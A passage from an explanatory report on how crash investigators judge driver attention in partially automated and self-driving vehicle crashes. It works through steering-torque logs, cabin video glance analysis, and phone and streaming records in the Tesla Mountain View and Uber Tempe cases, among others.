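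Morando and colleagues found that drivers' attention dropped as soon as they switched the system on and did not decline gradually the longer it stayed on. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a driver who switched Autopilot on ten seconds before a crash, as the Delray Beach driver did, was still as attentive as he had been while steering for himself.

Mueller and colleagues followed newcomers as they learned the system, which neither of the other two studies did. They gave 2020 Model 3s to fourteen people who had never used partial automation, trained them for an hour and a half, and let them use the cars as their own for a month. Cameras filmed the driver's face, the seat area, the car's display and the road ahead. Autopilot was not yet using the Model 3's cabin camera to monitor drivers, so they could prevent the reminders only by applying torque to the steering wheel.

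Drivers received 3,858 attention reminders over 1,233 trips during the month. Trained annotators reviewed the video frame by frame from ten seconds before each sequence of reminders to ten seconds after it, marking where the driver was looking, whether his hands were on the wheel and what else he was doing. In the preprint, Mueller and colleagues report that drivers learned to respond to the reminders faster, so fewer escalated in the second half of the study. Over the same period, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they set off more first-stage reminders.

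So the drivers' responses improved while their attention got worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers responded to alerts within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. In 72 cases they were too slow to stop the alerts from escalating. In sixteen of those cases the car locked the driver out of Autopilot, and twelve of them involved the same driver.

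The study had only fourteen drivers, one of them very unusual, so the exact rates may not hold for anyone else. The annotators also coded only the periods around reminders, so the study provides little evidence about how people behaved during long stretches without one. Mueller and colleagues drew the fairly hopeful lesson that people do learn a system's limits, so better safeguards could teach better habits.

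A practiced driver's prompt response to an alert may reflect familiarity with the timer more than attention to traffic. The Williston driver's record looks like an example, with 21 first chimes in one day and no second chime. It would help an investigator to know how long the driver had owned the car before inferring much about attention from prompt responses.

### How much a missing reading is worth

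Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a missing torque reading should move an investigator's opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a given moment the car detects no torque from 40% of attentive drivers and from 60% of distracted ones. Suppose too that before opening the log the investigator thinks the driver was as likely to be distracted as attentive. The probability that he was distracted, given no torque, is then:

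P(distracted | no torque) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such drivers, 300 of the 500 distracted drivers and 200 of the 500 attentive drivers produce no torque. An investigator who accused everyone who produced no torque of being distracted would be wrong about 200 of the 500 people accused.

The log affects the investigator's estimate only through the ratio of the two rates, 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the investigator had started with a 20% suspicion of distraction, the same reading would raise it only to about 27%. If hands and eyes are unrelated, as Shutko and colleagues found, the ratio is about 1 and the missing torque should not change the investigator's estimate.

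A driver's grip usually lasts longer than a second, so six seconds without torque are not six independent pieces of evidence. A driver whose hand is resting too lightly to register at one second will almost certainly be holding the wheel the same way at the next, whether or not he is watching the road. Treating the seconds as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would overstate the evidence. Multiplying 1.5 by itself six times gives about 11.4, which would turn even odds into a probability of 92%.

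Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once torque has been absent for a second, the chance that it stays absent for another is 95% for an attentive driver and 97% for a distracted one. The first second still has a ratio of 1.5, but each of the next five has a ratio of only 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02. Together, the six seconds have a ratio of about 1.66, which raises the probability of distraction from 50% to 62%, two percentage points more than the first second alone.

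In the Mountain View log, the final gap in detected torque can be compared with earlier ones. Earlier in the final minute, the car had failed to detect torque for a total of 20 seconds over at most three gaps, so at least one of those gaps must have lasted nearly seven seconds. The final gap was therefore not unusual for this driver in that minute. 4brad also mentions a gap of about 30 seconds two or three minutes before the crash. The driver may have been distracted during all of these gaps or none of them, and the length of the last one cannot show which.

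A longer gap should be stronger evidence that the driver's hands were off the wheel, because over several minutes a hand on the wheel will usually shift enough to register. The gap of 3 minutes 41 seconds at Culver City is therefore better evidence of absent hands than the six seconds at Mountain View. To say how much better, an investigator would need to know how often attentive drivers in the same car, on the same sort of road, go that long without registering torque. The NTSB did not try to calculate this. It based its finding of inattention at Culver City on the lack of braking or steering, the driver's statement that he never saw the fire truck, and his coffee, bagel and radio.

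### A "poor surrogate", but a good record of steering

In the Williston investigation, the NTSB concluded that torque is a poor stand-in for engagement because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without assessing the road or the traffic. It repeated the point at its February 2020 meeting on Mountain View, where it called torque monitoring "a poor surrogate measure of driver engagement", as quoted in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*.

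This argument covers only drivers who touch the wheel without watching the road. An investigator also needs to consider Templeton's complaint about drivers who watch the road without producing torque, because it counts in the driver's favor when the log shows no torque.

In 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the company's decision to reject eye tracking on the ground that it was "ineffective", according to The Drive. The NTSB acknowledged in its 2026 report that cameras have faults too, but pointed out that a camera, unlike torque, gives direct information about where a driver is looking. It still considered a car that checks both an improvement on one that checks only torque.

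Torque is a much more reliable record of steering than of attention. A driver can watch the road for minutes without producing a reading, but swerving around an obstacle takes far more force than a resting hand supplies, and more than the small amount needed to register. If the log shows no torque, he very likely did not try to steer away.

NHTSA could establish from vehicle data how the driver responded in 135 crashes in which a Tesla struck something in its path. In 78% of them, the driver either did not steer or began to steer less than a second before impact. This finding is about what the drivers did, and it holds regardless of what their hands were doing beforehand.

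Torque can also help establish who turned the wheel. A steering-angle record shows that the front wheels moved, but in a car with partial automation, either the driver or the motor could have moved them. On the Mountain View driver's February 27 trip, when the car was detecting his hands, Autosteer turned six degrees toward the wedge and a 1.3-degree correction followed, according to Wagman. On March 23 the car detected no torque and no correction followed. The log could not establish where he was looking, but it was good evidence that Autopilot, not the driver, steered the car toward the barrier.

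## Video of the person behind the wheel

In Tempe, investigators had video of the test operator's face, so they did not have to infer from steering torque whether she was watching the road. But unanalyzed footage gives only an impression. In the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, two months after the crash, investigators wrote that she had glanced down "several times" before it. For the final report, they analyzed her glances in detail and counted 23 downward looks in the nearly three minutes before the crash.

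### Turning footage into glances

A glance is a continuous period in which the eyes rest on one area, such as the road or a screen. Before listing glances, an investigator has to line the video up with the car's data. Clock times are too rough for this because glance analysis has to be accurate to a fraction of a second. The NTSB put the Tempe crash at 9:58 p.m., while the records cited in azcentral's *Tempe police release report, audio, photo* (2018) put it at 10 p.m. The investigator does better to find an event that appears in both the video and the vehicle log, such as the jolt of the impact, and count frames back from there. A second shared event early in the drive, such as the car pulling away from a traffic light, shows whether the two recordings run at the same rate.

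The coder then steps through the video and marks the frame in which the eyes leave the road and the frame in which they come back. Each glance also gets a direction, such as ahead, to a mirror or down. The duration follows from the frame numbers:

d = (n₂ − n₁) / f

Here n₁ is the first frame with the eyes down, n₂ is the first frame with them up again, and f is the number of frames per second. For example, if the eyes go down in frame 1,200 and come up in frame 1,350, and the camera records 30 frames per second, the glance lasted 150 / 30 = 5 seconds.

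To calculate the share of time the driver spent looking down, the coder adds up the durations of the downward glances and divides by the length of the drive. It makes sense to leave out time when the car was stopped, which the speed log shows, because looking at a phone at a red light is much less dangerous than doing so at 45 mph.

At 30 frames a second, the gap between frames adds an error of only about a thirtieth of a second at each end of a glance. Using the wrong frame rate can cause much larger errors because it lengthens or shortens every measured glance in the drive. If the camera in the example recorded 25 frames a second, the same 150 frames would cover six seconds instead of five.

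Coders also have to agree on when a glance begins. Eyes take time to move from the road to a phone and back, and one coder may count that time as part of the glance while another leaves it out. The difference might be only a tenth or two of a second per glance, but it adds up over two hundred glances. To catch such differences, two people usually code the same stretch of video separately and compare results.

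The direction of a glance is harder to judge than its timing. When a person looks down, a windshield camera shows mostly forehead and eyelids. The coder can see that the eyes are off the road but has to estimate their target from the tilt of the head. Two objects 10 centimeters apart and 80 centimeters from the eyes differ in direction by only about 7 degrees, so the person can look from one to the other with a small eye movement hidden by the lowered lids. Darkness makes the estimate less reliable, and a camera framed on the face may not show the hands.

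Outside video recorded in the dark can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge what the driver could have seen. The pedestrian becomes visible in the Tempe car's forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably better than the video suggested.

### The NTSB's analysis

The camera facing the operator was part of a fleet-monitoring unit called Janus, which was separate from the cameras the car used to drive itself. The NTSB analyzed the operator's glances over the 39 minutes the car was on public roads before the crash. The car was stationary in traffic for 7.5 of those minutes. During the other 31.5 minutes, she looked down toward the bottom of the center console for about 10 minutes 43 seconds, or 34% of the time.

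The Uber test driver's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, during her first loop of the test route, on the section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit the pedestrian. At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car travels a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

Of the 23 looks in the last three minutes, seven lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The last look began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds, while the car traveled roughly 320 feet. She looked up about one second before impact. The car's data show that she began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

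The rest of the drive makes it hard to believe that the final look was just bad luck, because she looked away for more than five seconds at least once in those three minutes. Investigators who had seen only the final look might have blamed bad luck, since most drivers have at some point looked away for too long.

### The police analysis

Tempe police made their own count of the operator's downward glances from nine video segments covering the 11.8 miles before the crash. According to azcentral, they found that she looked down toward her right knee 204 times, for a total of 6 minutes 47 seconds out of nearly 22 minutes. Some press accounts round this total to "more than six minutes", and Courthouse News rounds it to "almost 7 minutes". It is 31% of the time, the share given in KTAR's *Report says Uber driver was watching TV show before fatal Tempe accident*.

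Sources differ on whether the 22 minutes include time when the car was stopped. Azcentral treats them as all the time that passed over those 11.8 miles, while Courthouse News describes them as time in motion. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) also applies "nearly a third" to the time when the car was moving.

The footage covers 11.8 miles, which suggests that the 22 minutes leave out some time. Uber's test route was an 11.2-mile loop, and the car had last driven that part of Mill Avenue about 23.5 minutes before the crash, so the footage should reach back further than that. Either police left out at least some of the time when the car was stationary or there were gaps between the nine segments.

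The count of 204 seems to include looks made while the car was stopped. Smart Cities Dive, citing Ars Technica, reports that 166 of the looks came while the car was moving, which leaves 38, or 19%, while it was stopped. By the NTSB's figures, the car was also stationary for 19% of the whole trip. If it was stationary for a similar share of the police footage, she looked down at about the same rate whether the car was moving or stopped.

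| | NTSB | Tempe police |
|---|---|---|
| Footage analyzed | 39 minutes on public roads, of which 31.5 moving | Nine segments, 11.8 miles, nearly 22 minutes |
| Direction of the looks | Bottom of the center console | Near the right knee |
| Time looking down | About 10 min 43 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Share of time | 34% | 31% |
| Number of looks | 23 in just under 3 minutes | 204, of which 166 while moving |
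| Length of the final look | About 5 s | 5.3 s by stopwatch, 4.2 s by the video player's timer |
| Eyes back on the road | About 1 s before impact | 0.50 s before impact |

The two totals differ mainly because the NTSB covered more of the drive. The small gap between the shares, 31% for the police and 34% for the NTSB, could come from how each look was timed. Counting an extra 0.2 seconds of eye movement in each of the 204 looks would add about 41 seconds to the police total, enough to raise the share to 34%. She may also have looked down more in the early part of the trip, which the police count did not cover. If the police figures are for moving time only, she would have had to look down for about 41% of the remaining nine and a half minutes to account for the whole gap.

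The police timed the final look in two ways and got different results. KTAR quotes their report as saying that the look lasted 5.3 seconds when they played the video at normal speed and used a stopwatch, and 4.2 seconds when they moved frame by frame and used the video player's built-in timer. The two measurements cannot both be right. A slow reaction with the stopwatch might explain a difference of a few tenths of a second, but not 1.1 seconds.

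A mismatch in frame rates could explain the difference. If the camera recorded 24 frames a second but the timing was based on 30, a 5.3-second look would be measured as about 4.2 seconds. The longer figure is closer to the NTSB's five seconds. It is also close to the "slightly more than five seconds" in a Voice Media Group article describing the clip that police released, although any fault in the clip's playback would also affect a time measured by watching it at normal speed.

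If the police used the same timer throughout, the 6 minutes 47 seconds could be too short as well. The 31% would still hold, because a slow timer shortens the measured times of the looks and the drive in the same proportion. The count of 204 does not depend on a timer, so the share and the count are safer to rely on than any of the durations.

The NTSB and the police differ by half a second on when she looked up, and this is harder to settle. She started steering about a second after looking up by the NTSB's figure, and a little under half a second after by the police figure. Half a second would be very quick for a surprised driver, so the NTSB's figure seems more likely. Either way, she looked up too late to stop the car.

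### What she was looking at

Both analyses show that the operator's eyes were off the road for about a third of the drive, but her gaze alone does not show what she was looking at, because the camera did not capture the bottom of the console. The NTSB's "bottom of the center console" and the police's "right knee" may well describe the same spot, since the driver's right knee is next to the console in a left-hand-drive car.

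The operator had a work-related reason to look at the center stack. Uber had mounted a tablet there, covering the Volvo's own screen, and her job included monitoring diagnostic messages on it and tagging unusual events. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The NTSB found a slot just below it that could have held a phone where the driver could easily see it, so glances at the phone and the tablet might have looked much alike on video.

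The tablet's log makes her explanation unlikely. She last used the tablet more than 19 minutes before the crash, when the car sounded an alert that the self-driving system was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet and switched the system back on. After that, the tablet displayed nothing that required her to touch it. A log of touches cannot establish whether she was looking at the screen, which still showed the route and the car's progress along it. But the route was not changing, which makes it a poor explanation for her looking down 23 times in three minutes.

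The best evidence of what she was looking at comes from earlier footage, when the car was still parked in Uber's garage. About 15 minutes before the drive began, the camera recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the center console, out of view. Before she reached the public road, she appeared several times to look toward something there and handle it. She then spent the drive looking at the same place. The video does not show the phone there, but she was probably looking at it.

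The video does not show what was on the safety driver's phone, since reading messages would look much the same as watching a show. Police examined her phones and found no sign that she had been texting or talking to anyone, according to Quartz's *The safety driver in the self driving Uber crash*. The case that she was watching television depends on streaming records. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the phone police said was near her right knee was not the one streaming the show. If they were right, her glances could not be tied to the show, but the count of them would still hold.

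Investigators did not need to identify what the driver was looking at to determine whether she was watching the road. Someone who looks at a company tablet for five seconds is as likely to miss a pedestrian as someone who looks at a television show for that long. The distinction matters a great deal to a prosecutor, however, because the driver's job included glancing at the tablet, while watching a show was a firing offense.

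The position of her hands was also uncertain. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this applied whenever the car was driving itself, not only in training. Police noted that her hands were out of frame when she looked down. The NTSB wrote in its final report that regular review of the footage could have shown whether operators were hovering their hands as required, which suggests that the camera would have captured hands in the required position. If so, hers were probably somewhere else, perhaps holding a phone or lying in her lap.

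### The "smirk or laugh"

According to the police report, as azcentral quotes it, Vasquez's face sometimes appeared "to react and show a smirk or laugh" while she was looking down. This reads like a description of someone enjoying a program. Courthouse News left out the police's "appears" and stated as fact that the recordings "show Vasquez smirking and laughing before the crash".

Her smile is weak evidence of what she was watching, since people also smile at jokes on the radio and at their own thoughts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the cabin recordings also show her yawning and singing. The singing is inconclusive too, because the program in question was a singing contest and she might have been joining in with a contestant or with a song on the radio.

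A useful test would compare her expressions when looking down with her expressions when looking at the road. She was looking down about 31% of the time, so if her smirks were unrelated to where she was looking, about six in every 20 would occur during downward looks. A coder who watched only those looks would still find plenty of smirks. If 18 in 20 occurred during downward looks, that would be good evidence that something down there was amusing her. The quoted passages mention smirks only while she was looking down, so they don't allow this comparison.

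Matching her expressions to the episode would provide stronger evidence. If she laughed a moment after each joke, that would strongly suggest she was following the program rather than reading diagnostic messages. This comparison would require the exact playback position throughout the drive and a coder who did not know in advance where the jokes were. A coder who already suspects that a person is watching television may interpret an expression as a smirk when another coder would call it a squint.

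An operator has little reason to smile at a map with no messages on it, so her repeated smiles while looking down are more likely if she was looking at a phone than at the tablet. The garage footage had already made a fairly strong case against her explanation, and the smiles add a little to it.

### A camera that gave no warnings

All of this analysis took place after the crash. The Janus camera recorded the operator, but nothing in the car used the images to judge whether she was watching the road, and Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The Volvo's factory-installed function for detecting driver alertness was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving, according to the NTSB's preliminary report.

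Uber later fitted its test cars with a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat has looked away for several seconds. The NTSB's glance data suggest that such a system, with a three-second threshold, would have chimed seven times in the last three minutes before the Tempe crash. This assumes that the final look was one of the seven looks longer than three seconds.

The last chime would have come about three seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 190 feet from the pedestrian. The car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph with the hard braking police found it capable of. The operator would have had a little under two seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and start braking, which is possible but tight. Earlier in the trip, she had answered the system's audible alert within three seconds. The six earlier chimes might have been more useful if any of them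 had led her to stop looking down.

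## Phone, game and streaming records

The Tempe camera recorded the operator looking down, but it did not capture the screen she was probably looking at. Phone records can sometimes show what was on a driver's screen. They come from the phone company, the phone itself and the companies whose apps run on it. Investigators rarely get all three, and a record that shows whether a driver was on a call may not show whether he was playing a game.

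### Carriers, handsets and app companies

A mobile carrier charges for calls, texts and data, so it keeps records of each. Call records list the number, start time and duration in seconds, and text records list the time the message passed through the network. Data records are much less detailed, usually listing only when a session began and how many bytes were sent and received. Investigators can get these records by subpoena or warrant without access to the phone.

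Calls and messages that go through an app do not appear in the carrier's records as calls or texts, because the carrier handles them as ordinary data. A game that works offline may not appear at all.

The phone itself holds more detailed records. Depending on the model, its software may store when the screen lit up, when someone unlocked the phone, which app was in the foreground (filling the screen and receiving touches) and sometimes the touches themselves. These records come closest to showing when and how the phone was used, but they are also the hardest to get. Investigators need the phone and usually its passcode, because modern phones encrypt most of what they store. Some of these records last only days or weeks.

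App and streaming companies log activity on their servers. A video service can look up which account requested a program, from which device and when. An online game's server might have a record of each move a player made, which would be far better evidence of play than a count of bytes. But investigators have to know which companies to ask, and those companies have to find the right account.

| Source | What it can time | What investigators need | What it misses |
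|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Calls, texts, data sessions | Subpoena or warrant | What the data was for, and anything done offline |
| Handset | Screen, foreground app, sometimes touches | The phone, and usually its passcode or the maker's help | Whether the driver was looking at it |
| App or streaming company | Log-ins, streams, moves in an online game | The right company and the right account | Who was using the account, and whether anyone was watching |

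A data session at the moment of a crash shows that the phone was switched on, but it is weak evidence that the driver was using it. Phones collect email, upload photographs and update apps when nobody is touching them, and an online game left open keeps exchanging data with its server while the player does something else.

The amount of data helps a little in identifying video streaming. At an assumed rate of 1 megabit per second, 42 minutes (2,520 seconds) of video comes to 2,520 megabits, or 315 megabytes, whereas checking for email might take a few hundred kilobytes. However, an app update could also be 315 megabytes. Investigators can compare the total with the same phone's traffic at an hour when its owner was asleep. If the phone often transfers that much data then, the total for the drive is very weak evidence of streaming.

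### Matching the phone's clock to the car's

The phone, the carrier, the streaming company and the car each record times from their own clocks. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet in a second, so even a small difference between clocks can make a message sent before a crash appear to have been sent after it, or the reverse.

As with cabin video, the remedy is an event that both clocks recorded. Suppose, with invented times, that a hands-free call connected at 8:00:02 according to the carrier and at 8:00:05 according to the car. The car's clock is three seconds ahead, so every carrier time needs three seconds added:

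t(car) = t(carrier) + 3 seconds

If the carrier logged a text at 8:20:10 and the car logged the crash at 8:20:12, the driver appears to have been texting two seconds before impact. If correcting for a three-second difference between the two clocks moves the text to 8:20:13, it went out one second after impact and may have been a call for help.

Real clocks can differ by much more than three seconds. In Philadelphia, the state police report put the crash at 3:20 a.m., while the NTSB put it at 3:16 based on the Ford's data. The driver's last phone call was at 3:07, nine minutes before the crash by the car's clock and thirteen by the police report. The NTSB also had to match the Ford telematics data to the timestamp in the driver monitoring module.

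Ford's emergency-call feature works through the driver's paired phone, and in that car it started a call about two seconds after the impact. If the carrier logged the attempt, an investigator could use it as a shared event to align the phone's clock with the car's to within a few seconds.

If a company stores times only to the minute, an event could have happened at any point in that minute, and no correction can narrow it down. Many companies log in universal time, and a detective who converts it wrongly can shift the whole record by an hour.

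### The game log at Mountain View

The Mountain View driver worked for Apple and was carrying a company-owned iPhone 8 Plus. With Apple's technical help, the NTSB recovered three unencrypted logs from it, according to the agency's factual report as quoted in Torque News' *Was Tesla Driver Killed In Model X On Autopilot Playing Apple Videogame?* The logs showed that Three Kingdoms, a mobile strategy game in which players build a world and can compete with each other online, was active during his drive to work.

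The logs came from CrashReporter, iPhone software that records when an app malfunctions or uses too much of the phone's resources. It does not record what the owner does. According to TweakTown's *Tesla owner who died in horrific car crash was playing mobile games*, one entry showed the game exceeding its memory limit at 9:06 a.m., and another showed it was "extremely active" at 9:10. The car hit the barrier at 9:27.

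So the 9:10 entry is evidence about a moment 17 minutes before the crash. The driver could have put the phone down at 9:11 or kept playing until the crash. CrashReporter makes no entry when a game is running normally, so a lack of later entries would not mean that he had stopped.

According to the steering-torque log, the last continuous stretch of Autopilot began at about 9:08, and all three hands-on alerts came in its first four minutes. The car was therefore going long enough without detecting torque to warn the driver at about the time of the 9:10 entry, when the game was making heavy use of the phone. That fits a man playing with both hands on his phone, and it is probably the best evidence that he played during the drive at all.

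The 9:06 entry may support the same conclusion. An iPhone often closes an app that exceeds its memory limit. If it did so here, somebody must have reopened the game for it to be active at 9:10. But TweakTown describes the phone as a test device with special logging, and the game may have kept running on such a phone.

The NTSB also had a chart of data use from the carrier, AT&T. Torque News thought it showed heavy data use before the crash and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. An online game would use data even if the driver had left it open on the seat, so the chart does little to show whether the driver was playing.

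The agency noted in its factual report that most people playing the game on a phone that size use both hands to hold it and control the action. But it also said the log data could not establish whether the driver was holding the phone, or "how interactive he was with the game", when he crashed.

The remark about both hands, taken with the torque data, is evidence against the idea that he played without a break. In the last minute, the car detected torque on the steering wheel for 34 seconds. Unless a knee or forearm produced it, he had at least one hand on the wheel during those seconds and was not playing in the usual way. He could still have been tapping with one thumb, or have gone back to the game in the final six seconds, when the car detected no torque.

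### From a caveat to "likely"

The caveat became public in February 2020. Later that month, the NTSB adopted a probable cause attributing the driver's lack of response to "distraction likely from a cell phone game application" and to overreliance on Autopilot. The change did not come from any new log of the final seconds.

In that phrase, "likely" qualifies only the game. The agency was confident that the driver was distracted and thought the game was the probable source. It worded its Philadelphia finding the same way, stating the driver's disengagement as a fact and calling cell phone use the likely reason.

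Confidence that the driver was distracted rests mostly on evidence from outside his phone, above all his failure to correct a steering fault that he had dealt with on earlier trips. Torque readings from the last minute before the crash make it unlikely that he was asleep or had passed out. If he was distracted, the game is the obvious candidate, because it had been running on that drive. Benzinga reports that phone data also showed a pattern of active play on his morning commutes in the days before the crash.

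The evidence seems to support "likely", but nothing stronger. He might have been reading a message, looking at the car's screen or thinking about work. His habit of playing on the commute makes the game a better guess than any of these, but it doesn't show that he was looking at the phone at 9:27.

Some later accounts went further than the factual report, which said only that the game was active during the trip. Benzinga, for example, wrote that, according to the NTSB's initial findings, the game was the foremost app on the phone during the crash.

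### The phone in the family's lawsuit

The driver's family sued Tesla in 2019 for negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, leading owners to believe they did not have to stay vigilant. Tesla responded that the driver had been playing a game. A jury that accepted this could put much of the blame on him.

Graf (2024), in *Family of Apple engineer killed in EV crash say former employer is*, set out both sides' arguments days before the trial was due to start. Tesla relied on forensic examinations of the phone and on a sworn statement from James Harding, an engineering manager at Apple, who had analyzed unencrypted data from it. Harding said the data "suggests possible user interaction, which might be a screen touch or button press". (The article identifies the game as Sega's Total War: Three Kingdoms. That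 must be a mix-up, since Sega did not release that game until 2019, and then for personal computers.)

Harding hedged his sentence with "suggests", "possible" and "might", but Benzinga reported that he had asserted the driver was actively engaged in the game at the time of the crash. A touch on the screen would be much better evidence than a data session, because a touch usually requires a person. A touch two seconds before impact would nearly prove Tesla's case, but one two minutes before would leave the driver plenty of time to look up. A button press is weaker evidence than a touch, since people press a button to lock a phone before putting it away.

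The family's lawyers replied that an app open on the screen does not prove anyone was playing it. Benzinga reports a further argument, that the driver merely let games run in the background to gather data. This is possible, because many world-building games reward players for leaving them running, but it fits poorly with his history of active play on earlier commutes and the unusually heavy load on his phone at 9:10. The first argument is better because it does not depend on his habits. An open app cannot establish what he was doing in the last few seconds, which is what Tesla had to show.

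The two sides also fought over access to evidence. The family accused Apple of "secretly" helping Tesla, and complained that Tesla had hidden its questioning of Harding until after the deadline for gathering evidence. They tried to make Apple hand over more information, but Apple objected that it was confidential. A manufacturer that can read its own phone's logs has a powerful position in such a dispute, much as Tesla did with the car's data. If only one side can get an expert explanation of a log entry, the other side cannot easily challenge it.

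That dispute was still unresolved when the case settled. At a hearing on April 8, 2024, the judge postponed Apple's request to quash a subpoena because Tesla and the family were close to an agreement, according to the minutes in Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Huang vs. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2024). They settled that day, the day before the trial was due to begin, for a sum that the court documents did not disclose.

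The dispute about the phone continued without Tesla, because the family was also suing the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) over the state of the highway, and Caltrans wanted to tell the jury about the game. According to Daily Journal's *Caltrans wants to argue driver of crashed Tesla was playing video game* (2024), the family asked the judge to exclude any suggestion that the driver had been playing during the crash sequence. In May the judge held a hearing on Harding's evidence and made a ruling, which presumably went against the family at least in part, since they asked her to reconsider it. Caltrans opposed that request, and the *Declaration of Philip DiBoise in Support of Caltrans Opposition to Plaintiffs Motion* (2024) supported its opposition.

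The minutes in Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Sz Huang et al vs Tesla Inc. et al* (2024) record that the judge admitted an AT&T spreadsheet as an exhibit for Caltrans on the last day of argument. The jury does not seem to have needed it. Question 3 on Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) was whether Caltrans had known of the dangerous condition for long enough to protect against it. The jurors apparently answered no, and the form's instructions were to stop there, before question 8 on whether the driver had been negligent, so after five years of litigation no jury had decided what he was doing with his phone.

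### The Hulu records in Tempe

The Tempe operator had a personal phone and a work phone with her. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, she told investigators that neither was in use until she called 911 after the crash, and that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface.

Police obtained a warrant and recovered two LG smartphones. Quartz reports that one had the Netflix, YouTube and Hulu apps, so detectives asked the companies for the operator's viewing records. Netflix and Google, which owns YouTube, found that she had not been watching anything on their services before the crash. Hulu first sent data for the wrong account. Its records for the right one showed The Voice, a television talent show, streaming for much of the hour before the crash.

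Police might have concluded that the driver's phones were not streaming anything if the stranger's account had been idle that night, or accused her of watching the wrong program if it had been in use. A name or an email address can match more than one account, and several people may share one login.

Hulu's second answer identified the device, its internet address and its internet provider, as well as the account. A device identifier lets police check that the stream went to a phone in the car and not to a television at home. Quartz suggests that Hulu would have known where the device was, but an internet address on a mobile network usually gives only a rough location, so matching the identifier to the phone is better evidence.

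The stream lasted 42 minutes and ended at 9:59 p.m., according to Claims Journal's *Operator Watching ‘The Voice’ Before Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2018). If it ran without a pause, it began at about 9:17. The car had left Uber's garage at 9:14 and reached public roads at about 9:19, so the show was playing for nearly the whole test drive.

It is harder to establish when the stream ended. Hulu gave the time as 21:59:00, and the zero seconds suggest it was rounded to the minute. The NTSB put the crash at about 9:58, and on that timing the stream ended after the impact. Quartz writes that she was watching until around a minute before the crash, which would fit a later crash time, such as the 10 p.m. that azcentral took from other records. The difference matters because if the show stopped a minute before the crash, she was not looking at it in the last six seconds. The 911 call could help settle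 the timing, since the carrier would have recorded the time of the call and the cabin camera should have recorded her making it.

None of this rescues her first statement. One of her phones was streaming during the drive, whatever she was doing with it.

### Watching or listening

Her defense later said that she had been listening to The Voice, not watching it, while she looked at a work device. Her lawyers maintained that the phone near her right knee was not the one playing the show.

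Hulu's records can't be used to establish which of the two versions is true, because its servers send the same video and audio whether someone is watching the phone or it is lying face down on the passenger seat. Many people play television programs in the background without watching them, and a singing contest suits that better than most programs.

The cabin video partly fits the defense account. It shows her putting a phone at the bottom of the center console before the drive, but not which of her two phones it was. Her smiles are as consistent with listening as with watching.

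It is harder for the defense to explain why the video shows her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A television show gives a constant reason to look, whereas work messages normally come in bursts. If the work device was the tablet, the explanation is unlikely, because the tablet's log shows she had not touched it for more than 19 minutes. If it was the work phone, she had told the NTSB that this phone was not in use either. Uber's spokesperson also said its ban covered any mobile device, so a work phone was not obviously exempt.

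The driver seems more likely to have been watching the show than only listening to it, but the published evidence does not prove this. Two further checks could have come close. The work phone's logs might show whether its screen was on and which app was in front. The second check is to compare the stream's exact start time with the video, which shows her handling something in the console before she reached the public road, at roughly the time the stream must have started. If she touched the object at the moment the show began, it was almost certainly the phone playing the show.

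Police concluded in 2018 that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and that she could face a charge of vehicular manslaughter. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. Her plea therefore established that she had been reckless, but without a trial, no jury weighed the streaming records against the defense's explanation.

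### Records that investigators could not get

In the San Antonio crash, the carrier's records for the Ford driver's phone showed that he had made no calls and sent no texts in the three hours before the crash, and had used the phone very little over the previous three days. But police body-camera footage showed him with a second phone, which investigators linked to an internet-calling number. Calls on such a number travel as data, so the company that provides the number holds the call records.

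The NTSB exchanged several emails with that company, Google, and sent it multiple subpoena requests, but Google had supplied nothing when the agency published its report more than two years after the crash. The driver told Ford that he had not used his phone. The records for his first phone support his statement for calls and texts, but there is nothing to check it against for the second phone.

Google's records might not have helped much, because they would probably have listed calls and messages without showing whether he had a map or a video open. The car's infotainment system was another possible source, since such systems often store which phones have connected to them and when. The NTSB could not read that data either. Ford said that no commercially available equipment could extract it at the time.

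The agency reached a finding despite the gap because it had other evidence that the driver was looking at the car's own center screen. That evidence was gaze data and his admission that he might have glanced at the screen. The records in the file do not establish whether he was also using the second phone.

The missing evidence matters more in the Philadelphia crash, which the NTSB did blame on phone use. The NTSB obtained 72 hours of the driver's call records, which showed five incoming calls between 2:24 and 3:07 a.m., none longer than five seconds, and a five-second outgoing call at 3:07. Before those calls, she had last used the phone at around 10 the previous evening. She was not talking or texting when she hit the stopped car at 3:16.

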